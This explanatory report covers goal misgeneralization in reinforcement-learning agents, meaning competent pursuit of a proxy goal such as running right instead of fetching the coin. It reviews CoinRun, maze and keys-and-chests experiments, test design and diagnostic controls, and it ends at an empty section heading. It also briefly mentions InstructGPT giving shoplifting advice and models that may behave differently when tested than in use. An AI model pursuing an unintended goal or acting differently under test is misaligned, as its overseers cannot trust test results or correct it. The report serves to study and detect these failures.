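# Goal misgeneralization testbeds: which tests, training diversity and interpretability checks catch a proxy goal

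## Four environments in which agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained system acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Most research on it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for its actions. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. In the experiments below, the policy is a neural network, so nobody can read its goal from the code.

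The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization are four small experiments by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play simple video games, then changed one feature of each game. The agents still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal. A 2021 version of the work called this "objective robustness failure"; the present name comes from a group at DeepMind that was working on the same problem. The agents are tiny by current standards, and each took about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor. They remain useful because their failures are easy to see. In one game, for example, anyone can watch the agent run past the coin it was trained to collect.

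### The coin at the right-hand end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game built at OpenAI to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles and monsters stand in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and play stops when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. The agent sees the game screen as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels.

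A level is one generated instance of the game, with its own layout and arrangement of objects. A program uses a number, the seed, to determine how many sections the level has, how high and long they are, and where the obstacles stand. This method, called procedural generation, gives researchers a practically endless supply of different levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) later made CoinRun the first of 16 such games in a collection called Procgen. Langosco and colleagues adapted all four of their experiments from that collection.

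CoinRun generates an endless supply of levels to stop agents from memorizing them. Cobbe and colleagues tested two networks in their main comparison. With the better one, an agent trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. An agent that met a new level in every episode solved 98% of new ones.

The training and test levels came from the same generator, which always put the coin at the far right, so the agent's 98% on unseen levels doesn't show that it learned to fetch coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same failure, defines the two candidate goals as reward functions. The true reward R is 1 when the agent first gets the coin and 0 otherwise. A second function, R′, is 1 when the agent first reaches the right-hand end of the level. On every level of the ordinary game, a run that earns one reward also earns the other, so neither the training reward nor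 a test on held-out levels can show which goal the agent is pursuing.

Here, R is the intended goal, which is what training rewards. R′ is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that agents could pursue in training for nearly the same reward.

To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in the usual way, on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a 10-point coin always at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at a random reachable spot, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind got the same result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with a different learning algorithm and network, so the behaviour is unlikely to be a quirk of one training set-up. In videos on the paper's web page, their agent still dodges monsters and obstacles and heads for the end of the level, but time runs out with the reward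 at zero.

An agent can also score zero because it stops acting competently in the new situation, for example by walking into a saw or getting stuck against a crate. This is a capability failure. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The score alone does not distinguish the two, and later sections of this report cover the tests that do.

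Langosco and colleagues cautiously classify the CoinRun agent's proxy goal as moving right. The same runs would also fit an agent that heads for the tall wall at the end of the level, and the group needed a further experiment to choose between the two explanations. A tester who sees an agent ignore the coin knows that its goal is wrong but still has to find out what the goal is.

### Cheese, lines and gems

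Two of the experiments use Procgen's maze game, in which the player is a mouse looking for cheese. The generator builds a new maze for each level, from 3 by 3 cells up to 25 by 25, and in the original game it can place the cheese anywhere in the maze.

In the first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the top-right corner throughout training, then placed it randomly for the test. The mouse still went to the top-right corner. It had learned to go to a particular place, whereas CoinRun's agent had learned to go in a particular direction. The mouse could still solve mazes, since it reached the corner in ones it had never seen.

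*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network from the same group whose cheese had appeared anywhere within the top-right 5 by 5 cells during training. In some test mazes the network ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese. The paper concludes that the network pursues more than one goal and that which one it follows depends on the maze. "The agent wants the corner" is therefore a convenient but slightly oversimplified summary of the earlier result. A tester who tries only one or two mazes could conclude either that the agent seeks the corner or that it seeks the cheese.

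The second maze experiment removed position as a cue by placing the reward, a yellow diagonal line, at a random spot during training. At test, the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. It usually went for the yellow gem.

This experiment differs from the other three, in which the reward still applies at test and the agent misses some of it. Here the training reward was for reaching an object that was both yellow and a line, and the test maze contains no such object. Langosco and colleagues say that if the designer wanted lines and not gems, the agent has the wrong goal. A designer who wanted yellow objects would call the same behaviour a success. Langosco and colleagues label the case observation ambiguity, because several visible features marked the target in training and nothing in training showed which of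 them mattered. The experiment is weak evidence that an agent can act against its reward. It is better evidence that a designer may leave the goal ambiguous without noticing, and that training will then resolve the ambiguity in some way.

### Keys and chests

In all three experiments so far, the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training, so the agent had no evidence against it. The fourth experiment suggests that goal misgeneralization can happen without a perfect match, so a designer who finds and removes such matches may not prevent it.

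Langosco and colleagues built the keys-and-chests environment from Heist, a Procgen maze game about keys and locks. The agent picks up a key by walking over it. If it walks over a chest while holding at least one key, the chest opens and one key is used up. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

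The ratio of keys to chests determines which object the agent should look for. On a level with K keys and C chests, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. In training C = 2K, so the maximum is K. Each key the agent fails to collect means one fewer chest opened, while chests are so common that it will come across one anyway, so a policy that hunts for keys does very well. At test K = 2C, so the maximum is C. Half the keys are now worthless, and the agent should look for chests.

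The agent took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This reduced its discounted reward, because the training algorithm multiplies rewards by 0.999 for each time step of delay, so a chest opened 100 steps later is worth about 10% less. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in the top-right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those while chests remained unopened.

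Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as gathering as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They call the proxy instrumental because keys are a means to the reward, but the agent learned to pursue them for their own sake.

In the keys-and-chests environment, the agent earned a reward for opening each chest but none for picking up keys, so collecting every key without opening a chest would have earned nothing. Every training episode therefore contained data that could have taught the agent the difference between collecting keys and opening chests, but it still learned to value keys. A tester cannot conclude that an agent learned the right goal just because the training reward distinguished that goal from the proxy.

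### A correct reward and a wrong goal

These failures occurred even though the reward was written correctly. They therefore differ from reward misspecification, or specification gaming, in which the reward itself encourages something the designer does not want. If CoinRun had given 10 points for reaching the right-hand end of the level, an agent that ran past the coin would have been doing exactly what it was rewarded for, and the remedy would have been to correct the reward. In the game that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, so the reward needed no correction.

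Shah and colleagues describe the difference in terms of three objectives: what the designers wish for, what they write down as the training score, and what the system's behaviour turns out to serve. A badly written reward opens a gap between the first and the second. Goal misgeneralization opens one between the second and the third. In their terms the feedback in the first case is incorrect, and in the second it is correct but underspecified, because more than one goal fits all the feedback the system received. (Many writers call these the problems of outer and inner alignment.)

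Langosco and colleagues also note that an agent exploiting a bad reward scores highly on that reward while it misbehaves, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. Testers can therefore detect misgeneralization with the existing reward function, as long as they run and score the agent in a situation where the intended and proxy goals lead to different behavior.

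Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from a faulty reward when the reward comes from human feedback instead of a program. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It nonetheless gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the training contained few harmful requests, the model may have learned to give informative answers regardless of harm, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its labellers to rank helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the labels on such questions were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. CoinRun avoids this ambiguity because its only reward is the coin.

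### Why the distinction from lost skill matters

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal usually does more harm than one that has lost its skills. Shah and colleagues show this with a three-dimensional game in which an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent, a capability failure that did little harm. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as closely and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. It ended up scoring far worse than an agent moving at random.

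Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward in the new environment while it appears to pursue some other goal competently. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal there, in the sense that a little further training or prompting would bring out the behaviour. The difference could matter for CoinRun, because Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their agent might not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. The agent meets the looser definition either way, since it runs competently to the wrong place, but applying the stricter one requires first working out whether the fault lies in its goal or its perception. Recent work mostly uses the looser definition. For example, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes goal misgeneralization as competent behaviour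 towards unintended goals on inputs unlike those of training. This report uses the term in that sense too.

### Two conditions for the failure

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions without which goal misgeneralization cannot occur:

1. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
2. There must be some proxy that goes along with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new situation.

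Without the first condition, the agent tends to memorize sequences of moves that work on its training levels and fail on others. The CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels, which succeeded on 67% of new ones, is partway to that state. The second condition must hold if the agent did well in training, because it could only have earned reward there if the goal its behaviour served correlated with reward.

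Procgen's designers varied layouts, obstacles and backgrounds to get agents that generalize, and they succeeded. But Langosco and colleagues point out that this variety did not stop agents from learning proxy goals. An agent trained on a hundred thousand different platform levels learns to run and jump almost anywhere, but if the coin is always at the right-hand end, nothing in training distinguishes getting the coin from reaching that end. Training has to vary the feature that the proxy depends on, which here is the coin's position. A later section discusses how much variation is enough.

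Langosco and colleagues also consider both conditions weak, since almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee the failure. They argue that the outcome depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn with its training algorithm. A proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended goal does, or it may come up more often. Keys, for example, come up more often because the agent must reach a key before it can open any chest. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which selected for descendants and produced people who care about food and love.

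That account is plausible after the fact but much less useful beforehand, because it gives no reason to expect an agent to choose yellow over diagonal. Shah and colleagues concede that the whole framework has this limitation. It identifies both the intended and the unintended goal as possible outcomes of training, but not which one to expect. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tests how well behaviour can be predicted from training. The study trains agents with over 100 training pipelines and runs each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

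### What the experimenters knew in advance

In each of the four experiments, the test deliberately changed the exact feature on which the proxy depended. Langosco and colleagues had created the corner proxy themselves by keeping the cheese in the corner during training, and a 2019 proposal for the keys-and-chests game already included the prediction that an agent would become obsessed with keys. They wanted to show that the failure exists, so it made sense to design experiments that would produce it. These experiments leave open how often agents learn the wrong goal when nobody has set up the environment to cause it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in many of their own examples, although the agent that followed the wrong bot was found in an existing system.

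CoinRun falls somewhere between environments built to induce a proxy goal and those where one was found by accident. The coin had been at the right-hand end since the game's first release, but its designers didn't put it there to create a proxy. They also tested their agents on thousands of new levels, more than most people did at the time, but the coin was in the same place in all of them.

The question for the rest of this report is whether a tester who did not know the proxy could have found it before deployment. In CoinRun, such a tester might begin by listing everything that stayed the same in training. The character always starts on the left, and there is always one coin, which lies at the far right and, in the version Langosco and colleagues used, next to a wall. This list is short enough to work through by hand. For real-world systems, Shah and colleagues mention constants such as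 the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and they regard foreseeing all the relevant ones as a core difficulty.

The tester can't use the training score to decide which item to vary first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows formally that a policy with the wrong goal can get close to the highest possible average reward if the proxy and the true goal diverge rarely enough in training.

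## Choosing test situations in which the proxy and the intended goal diverge

Testing agents on held-out levels, which they did not see in training, catches those that have memorized their training levels. Such tests could not have revealed the proxy goal in CoinRun, because the held-out levels also had the coin at the right-hand end.

### What adding more levels tested

Cobbe and colleagues measured memorization in CoinRun thoroughly. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on a new level in every episode, then repeated the whole experiment five times with new sets. Each score averages 10,000 episodes. These are the results for the better of their two networks:

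| Training levels | Solved, training levels | Solved, new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 8,000 | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| New level every episode | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 8,000 training levels, the gap between the two columns is under one percentage point, and adding more levels hardly changes it. In later work on all 16 Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin had trained on 100,000 levels, so memorization is a poor explanation for its behaviour.

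Held-out levels catch real failures. In one Procgen experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which agents moved to the next level each time they solved one. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress. When the researchers chose the levels at random instead, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

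The gap between training and test scores only measures how much an agent depends on having seen a particular level before. Testing on more CoinRun levels would not have shown whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the far right of the level, because the coin is at the far right in every level the generator can produce from its 2³² (about 4.3 billion) seeds. Cobbe and colleagues also used success on new levels to compare ways of reducing memorization, such as covering random patches of the screen or replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones. Those comparisons don't distinguish between the two goals either.

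To find out what score is trivially achievable in each Procgen game, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy that could not see the screen. In CoinRun it scored 5 out of 10, which means that it got the coin in about half of the levels. This might have made a careful reader suspect that an agent could do well without learning to seek the coin, but it is only a weak hint, since the same kind of policy scored 4 out of 10 in the maze game, where the cheese moves around. Presumably it did so because some of the mazes are tiny.

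The original CoinRun study also included a game, CoinRun-Platforms, in which running right would not have been enough. Several coins are scattered at random across each level, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to collect them. Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents for this game and, as with CoinRun, used it to measure memorization. Testing an ordinary CoinRun agent in it would have given unclear results, because the levels are larger and the screen lacks the speed markers that CoinRun agents had learned to use. A tester could instead have copied only the random coin placement into ordinary CoinRun levels.

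### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a precise account of what the ordinary CoinRun levels lack. Write V(π, θ) for the average discounted reward that a policy π earns on a level θ under the intended goal R, and V′(π, θ) for what it earns under the proxy goal R′. The study sorts levels as follows:

- **Non-distinguishing level:** every policy that maximizes V′(π, θ) also maximizes V(π, θ). An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing, so training on the level gives it no reason to change.
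- **C-distinguishing level:** at least one policy that maximizes V′(π, θ) has V(π, θ) < max V(·, θ) − C. Pursuing the proxy can cost the agent more than C in intended reward. (C is a threshold here, not the number of chests.)

Suppose a mouse is in a maze with cheese 10 steps away along one passage and the corner 30 steps away along another. The intended goal, R, gives 1 point for the cheese, the proxy gives 1 point for reaching the corner for the first time, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999. The best policy for the cheese gets 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99. A mouse that pursues the corner can gain no more proxy reward once it arrives. It might then wander off and find the cheese, or stay in the corner and get nothing under R. Because the second outcome is possible, the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.99.

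A level with the cheese in the corner doesn't distinguish a cheese-seeking mouse from a corner-seeking one. The same is true if the cheese lies on the only route to the corner and play continues after the mouse eats it, because a corner-seeking mouse then eats the cheese on its way. Moving the cheese therefore usually separates the two goals but not always, so a tester has to check what a proxy-seeking agent would do in each maze. Langosco and colleagues had this problem when they tested colour against shape. In some mazes the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the yellow gem, so touching the line was not evidence of its preference. They excluded those cases and found that the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, in a sample of 102.

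The definitions also cover what happens between training and use. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share *a* of training levels is C-distinguishing, a larger share *b* of the levels met in deployment is C-distinguishing, and all the other levels are non-distinguishing:

0 ≤ a < b ≤ 1

The dangerous case is when *a* is close to 0 and *b* is close to 1. The agent then sees almost no evidence against the proxy during training, and the two goals conflict in almost every situation it meets afterwards.

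*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes the earlier Procgen experiments as shifts with *a* = 0. This is accurate for CoinRun and the maze with the cheese in the corner, but only roughly true of keys and chests, where collecting keys alone earned no reward even in training. In the paper's own version of that game, levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are accordingly described as only "approximately" non-distinguishing.

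### How many random levels a tester would need

A tester who doesn't know the proxy might hope to come across a distinguishing level by chance. If a share *a* of the possible test levels is distinguishing and the tester draws *n* of them independently, the probability of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Suppose one level in a thousand is distinguishing. The probability of drawing at least one such level in a test of 100 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 3,000 levels it is about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 3/*a* levels for a 95% chance, where *a* is the fraction of levels that are distinguishing. If that fraction is one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 levels. If *a* = 0, as in CoinRun, the probability is zero for any number of levels.

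Even when training includes a distinguishing level, its effect on the average score may be too small to notice. Suppose every return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction *a* of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly matches the best possible policy on the other levels and loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most *a* below the best possible average. This bound is the core of the proof in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that ordinary training can accept a policy with the wrong goal.

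With *a* = 0.001, the average success rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A tester would not detect a drop this small in CoinRun, where test scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.16 points even among agents trained on unlimited levels. Chance adds more noise. For an agent that solves 98% of levels, the standard error over 3,000 test levels is about 0.26 points.

The tester therefore has to look at individual levels. Among 3,000 of them, the 98% agent fails about 60 for ordinary reasons, such as jumping into a saw. On average only three levels are distinguishing, so even if the agent goes wrong on all three, they are a small share of its failures. The tester can recognize them because the agent survives and plays well but ends up in the wrong place. The score alone doesn't show this, so the tester also has to record where the agent finished and where the coin was.

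The formula overestimates the chance of catching an agent that follows the proxy only some of the time, like the maze network from the previous section, which went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. If an agent follows the proxy on a fraction *q* of distinguishing levels, the chance of seeing it do so at least once in *n* levels is 1 − (1 − *aq*)ⁿ. With *a* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.5, 3,000 levels give about a 78% chance instead of 95%.

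All of this argues for raising *a* in the test set instead of increasing *n*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does exactly that. For each of its three games it uses one level generator that produces mostly non-distinguishing levels and another that produces mostly distinguishing ones, and it tests each agent on 256 levels from the latter. That is plenty when nearly every level is informative. But the researchers could only write the second generator because they knew the proxy. (A later section covers methods that search for such levels automatically.)

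### Deciding what to change

Without that knowledge, the tester has to guess which features of the game the agent might rely on. In these games, the four obvious things to change are where objects are, what they look like, how many there are, and how the world behaves.

A sensible first step is to compare what the level generator varies with what the reward depends on. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the Procgen generator for CoinRun controls the number and type of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and type of obstacles. The list doesn't include the coin, which is the only source of reward. The descriptions of the other games suggest more candidates for testing. In Ninja, the reward is a mushroom at the end of the level, much like CoinRun's coin. In Jumper, a compass on the screen shows the direction and distance to the carrot the player must find, so an agent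 could learn to follow the compass without recognizing a carrot. A tester could check for this by making the compass point somewhere else.

The table applies the same approach to the four experiments of Langosco and colleagues.

| Experiment | Change that exposes the proxy | What might prompt a tester to try it |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Move the coin | The generator never varies the coin's position |
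| Maze with cheese in the corner | Move the cheese | The cheese is in the same place in every maze |
| Maze with a yellow line | Offer the colour and the shape on separate objects | The target always has the same colour and shape |
| Keys and chests | Supply more keys than chests | Training always has twice as many chests as keys |

In CoinRun and the corner maze, even a tester who knew nothing about the proxy had good reason to move the rewarded object, which is the change that exposes the proxy. Each game has only one such object, its position relative to the level never varies, and moving it is about the simplest edit possible. This is easier to see in hindsight. CoinRun had been public since 2018, but the first version of the work in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin dates from 2021.

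The yellow line is a harder case because a tester has to break the target down into features, such as colour, shape, thickness, angle and contrast with the background, and the list has no natural end. A tester who didn't know the proxy could reasonably have run this test. But the training reward doesn't determine whether colour or shape was intended, so the tester would have learned which one the agent preferred, not whether that preference was a mistake.

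In keys and chests, no object stays in one place, so a search for fixed positions finds nothing. Instead, the ratio of keys to chests stays constant. A tester might still find a revealing test by asking when the best strategy changes, which here happens when keys begin to outnumber chests. All of the training levels fall on one side of that point. To try the other side, a tester needs to understand the task but doesn't need to suspect that the agent has learned to pursue keys as a goal. This is probably the most useful of the four lessons for a tester, because it applies even when nothing on the screen looks suspiciously constant.

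Changes to the environment's physics have so far been more useful for identifying a proxy than for discovering that one exists. To find out whether the CoinRun agent was moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which fits "move right" but not "reach the wall". Researchers would be unlikely to try this test before they had seen the agent ignore the coin and thought of both explanations.

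#### One change at a time, or several

Changing one feature at a time makes a result easy to interpret. If the agent behaves well until the coin moves, the coin's position affects its behavior. This approach also requires few tests. With ten features that can each take one alternative value, there are 10 single changes, compared with 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations overall.

But changing one feature at a time can miss a proxy when the agent has more than one cue to rely on. Suppose we test the yellow-line agent in a maze with only a red line, then in one with only a yellow gem. It might go to both, since each resembles the target and there is nothing else to go to. Its preference for colour shows up only when both objects are in the same maze and it has to choose.

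If a test instead changes everything at once, the agent may fail because the world looks and behaves nothing like the one it trained in, so we learn little about its goal from a score of zero. A reasonable compromise is to begin with single changes to whatever earns the reward, then build levels in which two cues that always went together in training point to different places. This keeps the number of tests manageable, though it will miss proxies that depend on three or more features.

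### When training cannot settle which goal the agent has

When two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, a tester can't avoid this guesswork by studying the training more closely, at least without knowing which goals the learning algorithm tends to favour. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a lemma of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, but the lemma applies to goals of any sort.

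The lemma uses two definitions. A training environment is ambiguous between goals U and U′ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. The goals diverge substantially if, in some situation, every policy that is optimal for U′ does very badly on U. (This is stricter than the definition of a distinguishing level, which needs only one such policy.) According to the lemma, if both conditions hold and the training procedure may output any agent that is optimal in all the training situations, it may output one that pursues U′ where the goals diverge.

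The proof uses an agent that plays optimally for U′ in every situation. Because the training is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for U in every training situation, so the procedure may output it. In the situation where the goals diverge, the agent still plays optimally for U′ and therefore does very badly on U.

The lemma establishes only that the bad outcome may happen, and gives no probability for it. Friedl and colleagues assume that the training procedure is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. Real learning algorithms tend to produce some agents rather than others. Langosco and colleagues got the same proxy goals when they repeated training from different random starting points, so their procedure seems to have been far from indifferent. The lemma would not apply if developers could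 show that their algorithm reliably favors the intended goal, but nobody has a general way to show that.

The lemma also assumes that the agent plays perfectly in training and that training never distinguishes the two goals. It fits CoinRun closely but doesn't cover keys and chests, where the best policies for collecting keys and for opening chests already differ in training. The argument about average scores covers that case better, because it allows for agents that are only nearly optimal and for a small share of levels where the two goals require different behavior. Together, the two results explain why an agent can finish training with the wrong goal when evidence against that goal is absent or rare.

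Neither result rules out detecting a wrong goal by testing outside the training situations. The lemma assumes that the two goals diverge in some situation, where an agent pursuing U′ will do badly, but it doesn't show how to find that situation. Passing a test is less informative than failing one. If the CoinRun agent collects coins wherever they are, that rules out "move right", but the agent could still be pursuing anything round and yellow. Each test rules out only the goals that would have led to different behaviour in it, and only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. A later section shows that this is doubtful for some language models.

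The tester also needs to be able to tell whether the agent did the right thing. In CoinRun, anyone can see whether the agent got the coin. Friedl and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, the model might learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would say it is. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot, so the engineer's labels can't show which one the model learned. A tester could plant subtle bugs and record them, so that the right answer doesn't depend on the engineer noticing them, but this works only for the kinds of bug the tester can think of.

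## Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

A low score on a distinguishing level can mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or that it no longer plays well. A tester can separate the two with a few simple controls, most of which don't require guessing the proxy.

### Counting the ways to fail

Langosco and colleagues reported two separate failure rates for their CoinRun agents. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization when it reached the end without getting the coin.

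However, the capability failure rate comes from the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, while the goal misgeneralization rate comes from levels with a randomly placed coin. The first rate therefore shows that the agent plays well on familiar levels, but not that it still does after the change. This matters little in CoinRun, because moving the coin doesn't change the obstacles, and an agent that reaches the far end must have got past them. If a test changes the game's physics or appearance, the tester should also count deaths and stalls on the changed levels.

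Some of the successes also need checking, because an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it on its way. To measure how often this happens, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often the agent would have picked up an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than this baseline implies. So although the agent generally ran past the coin, it did not ignore it entirely.

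A tester can turn the baseline into a rough estimate of how often the agent really goes for the coin. Say that an agent that ignores the coin touches it in a fraction *b* of levels, and that the tested agent gets it in a fraction *p*. If the agent seeks the coin in a fraction *s* of levels and ignores it in the rest, then

p = s + (1 − s)b, so s = (p − b) / (1 − b)

With made-up values of *b* = 0.30 and *p* = 0.37, *s* is 0.10. A tester who looked only at the 37% would think that the agent wanted the coin in over a third of levels, when one in ten is closer. (The formula assumes that the agent always succeeds when it seeks the coin.)

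The invisible-object baseline is especially useful to a tester who doesn't know the proxy, because it involves only the rewarded object. If making the coin visible hardly changes how often the agent gets it, the agent isn't responding to the coin. The baseline can't show whether the agent fails to recognize the coin or recognizes it but doesn't pursue it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* adds two checks. The researchers first scored their agents on non-distinguishing levels, where a competent agent should do well whichever of the two goals it has. Every agent did well in both cheese-finding games. In keys and chests, all did well except those trained only on levels with many keys and few chests, which scored worse on levels with few keys and many chests.

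They then scored the agents on distinguishing levels using the proxy reward, such as a point for reaching the corner, which was never used in training. Agents that earned little of the intended reward on these levels earned a lot of the proxy reward, so they could still find their way through the maze, whereas an agent that had lost its skills would have scored badly on both.

The keys-and-chests game has no equally clear proxy reward, so the researchers recorded how many keys the agent was carrying on average. The distinguishing levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably putting too much effort into collecting them. This is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than reaching a corner, since an agent that wandered without finding a chest would also pick up keys.

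A tester has to name a proxy before scoring an agent on that proxy's reward, so the check can only confirm proxies the tester already suspects. Checking several proxies takes little extra work, though, because the tester can score the same recorded episodes on each one.

Speed is a more general measure of skill. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, put two objects in a small maze and measured how long agents took to reach either one. Their trained agents averaged 4 steps and an agent moving at random averaged 96, so a short episode indicates skill regardless of which object the agent pursued. They point out that the average can mislead. An agent that takes 4 steps in most levels but gets stuck in the others could average 200, which looks worse than random. They rarely saw this, but a tester can guard against it by also checking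 the median.

### A formal test for having a goal

Even with all of these controls, somebody still has to judge whether a run looks purposeful. Langosco and colleagues tried to replace that judgement with a calculation adapted from a 2018 paper by Laurent Orseau and others. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of positions and moves in an episode. In the first, an "agent" chose moves that lead towards some goal R. In the second, a "device" followed a fixed rule d that maps observations to moves without aiming at anything.

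Nobody knows in advance which goal or which rule to consider, so the method averages over all of them:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with goal R would produce the trajectory τ, and η_agt(R) is the prior weight on that goal. The second line defines p_dev(τ) in the same way for devices. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment together with p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. If an agent and a device are equally likely before the trajectory is observed, the probability that an agent produced it is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

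The test used a 20-by-20 grid of squares. The possible goals were to reach a particular accessible square or to reach the true goal wherever it was, and all had equal weight. The agent moves towards its goal but makes a random move with probability ε. The calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1 so that an imperfect route can still count as goal-directed. A device observes only whether the square it faces is empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

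Langosco and colleagues then scripted four kinds of trajectory. In the ordinary kind, the path leads straight to a goal in its usual place. For goal misgeneralization, they moved the goal but kept the path leading straight to the old place. For capability failure, they imitated a policy that had memorized one route. This policy starts somewhere new, moves at random for 50 steps, and follows the memorized route if it happens to cross it. In the fourth kind, a robust policy goes straight to the goal wherever it is.

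| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation. The capability failure takes 50 random steps, which no goal explains well, so it is about 14 times as likely to be a device as an agent. The misgeneralizing policy and the robust policy both go efficiently to a destination, so the calculation gives each a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and they can then be distinguished by their reward.

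A tester can use the same quantities to find which goal fits best, since the probability of each goal after seeing the trajectory is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R). In the grid, this would identify the proxy even if the tester had never suspected it, because the list of goals includes every accessible square.

That advantage disappears in larger environments. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose a useful list of weighted goals, and that the computation soon becomes intractable. One way to get p_agt(τ | R) would be to train agents on each candidate goal and see what they do. Their CoinRun agents each took about 30 hours to train, so training one agent per goal for even 400 candidates, roughly the number of squares in the grid, would take 12,000 hours of computing.

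The demonstration is also easier than a real case, because the researchers scripted the trajectories to be clear examples of each type. The CoinRun agent would be harder to classify, because "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" describes a goal reasonably well but could equally be a device's rule. The result would depend on how complicated a rule the tester allowed devices to have. The formula is therefore most useful as a definition, and in practice testers have used the simpler controls.

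### Which proxy fits the behaviour

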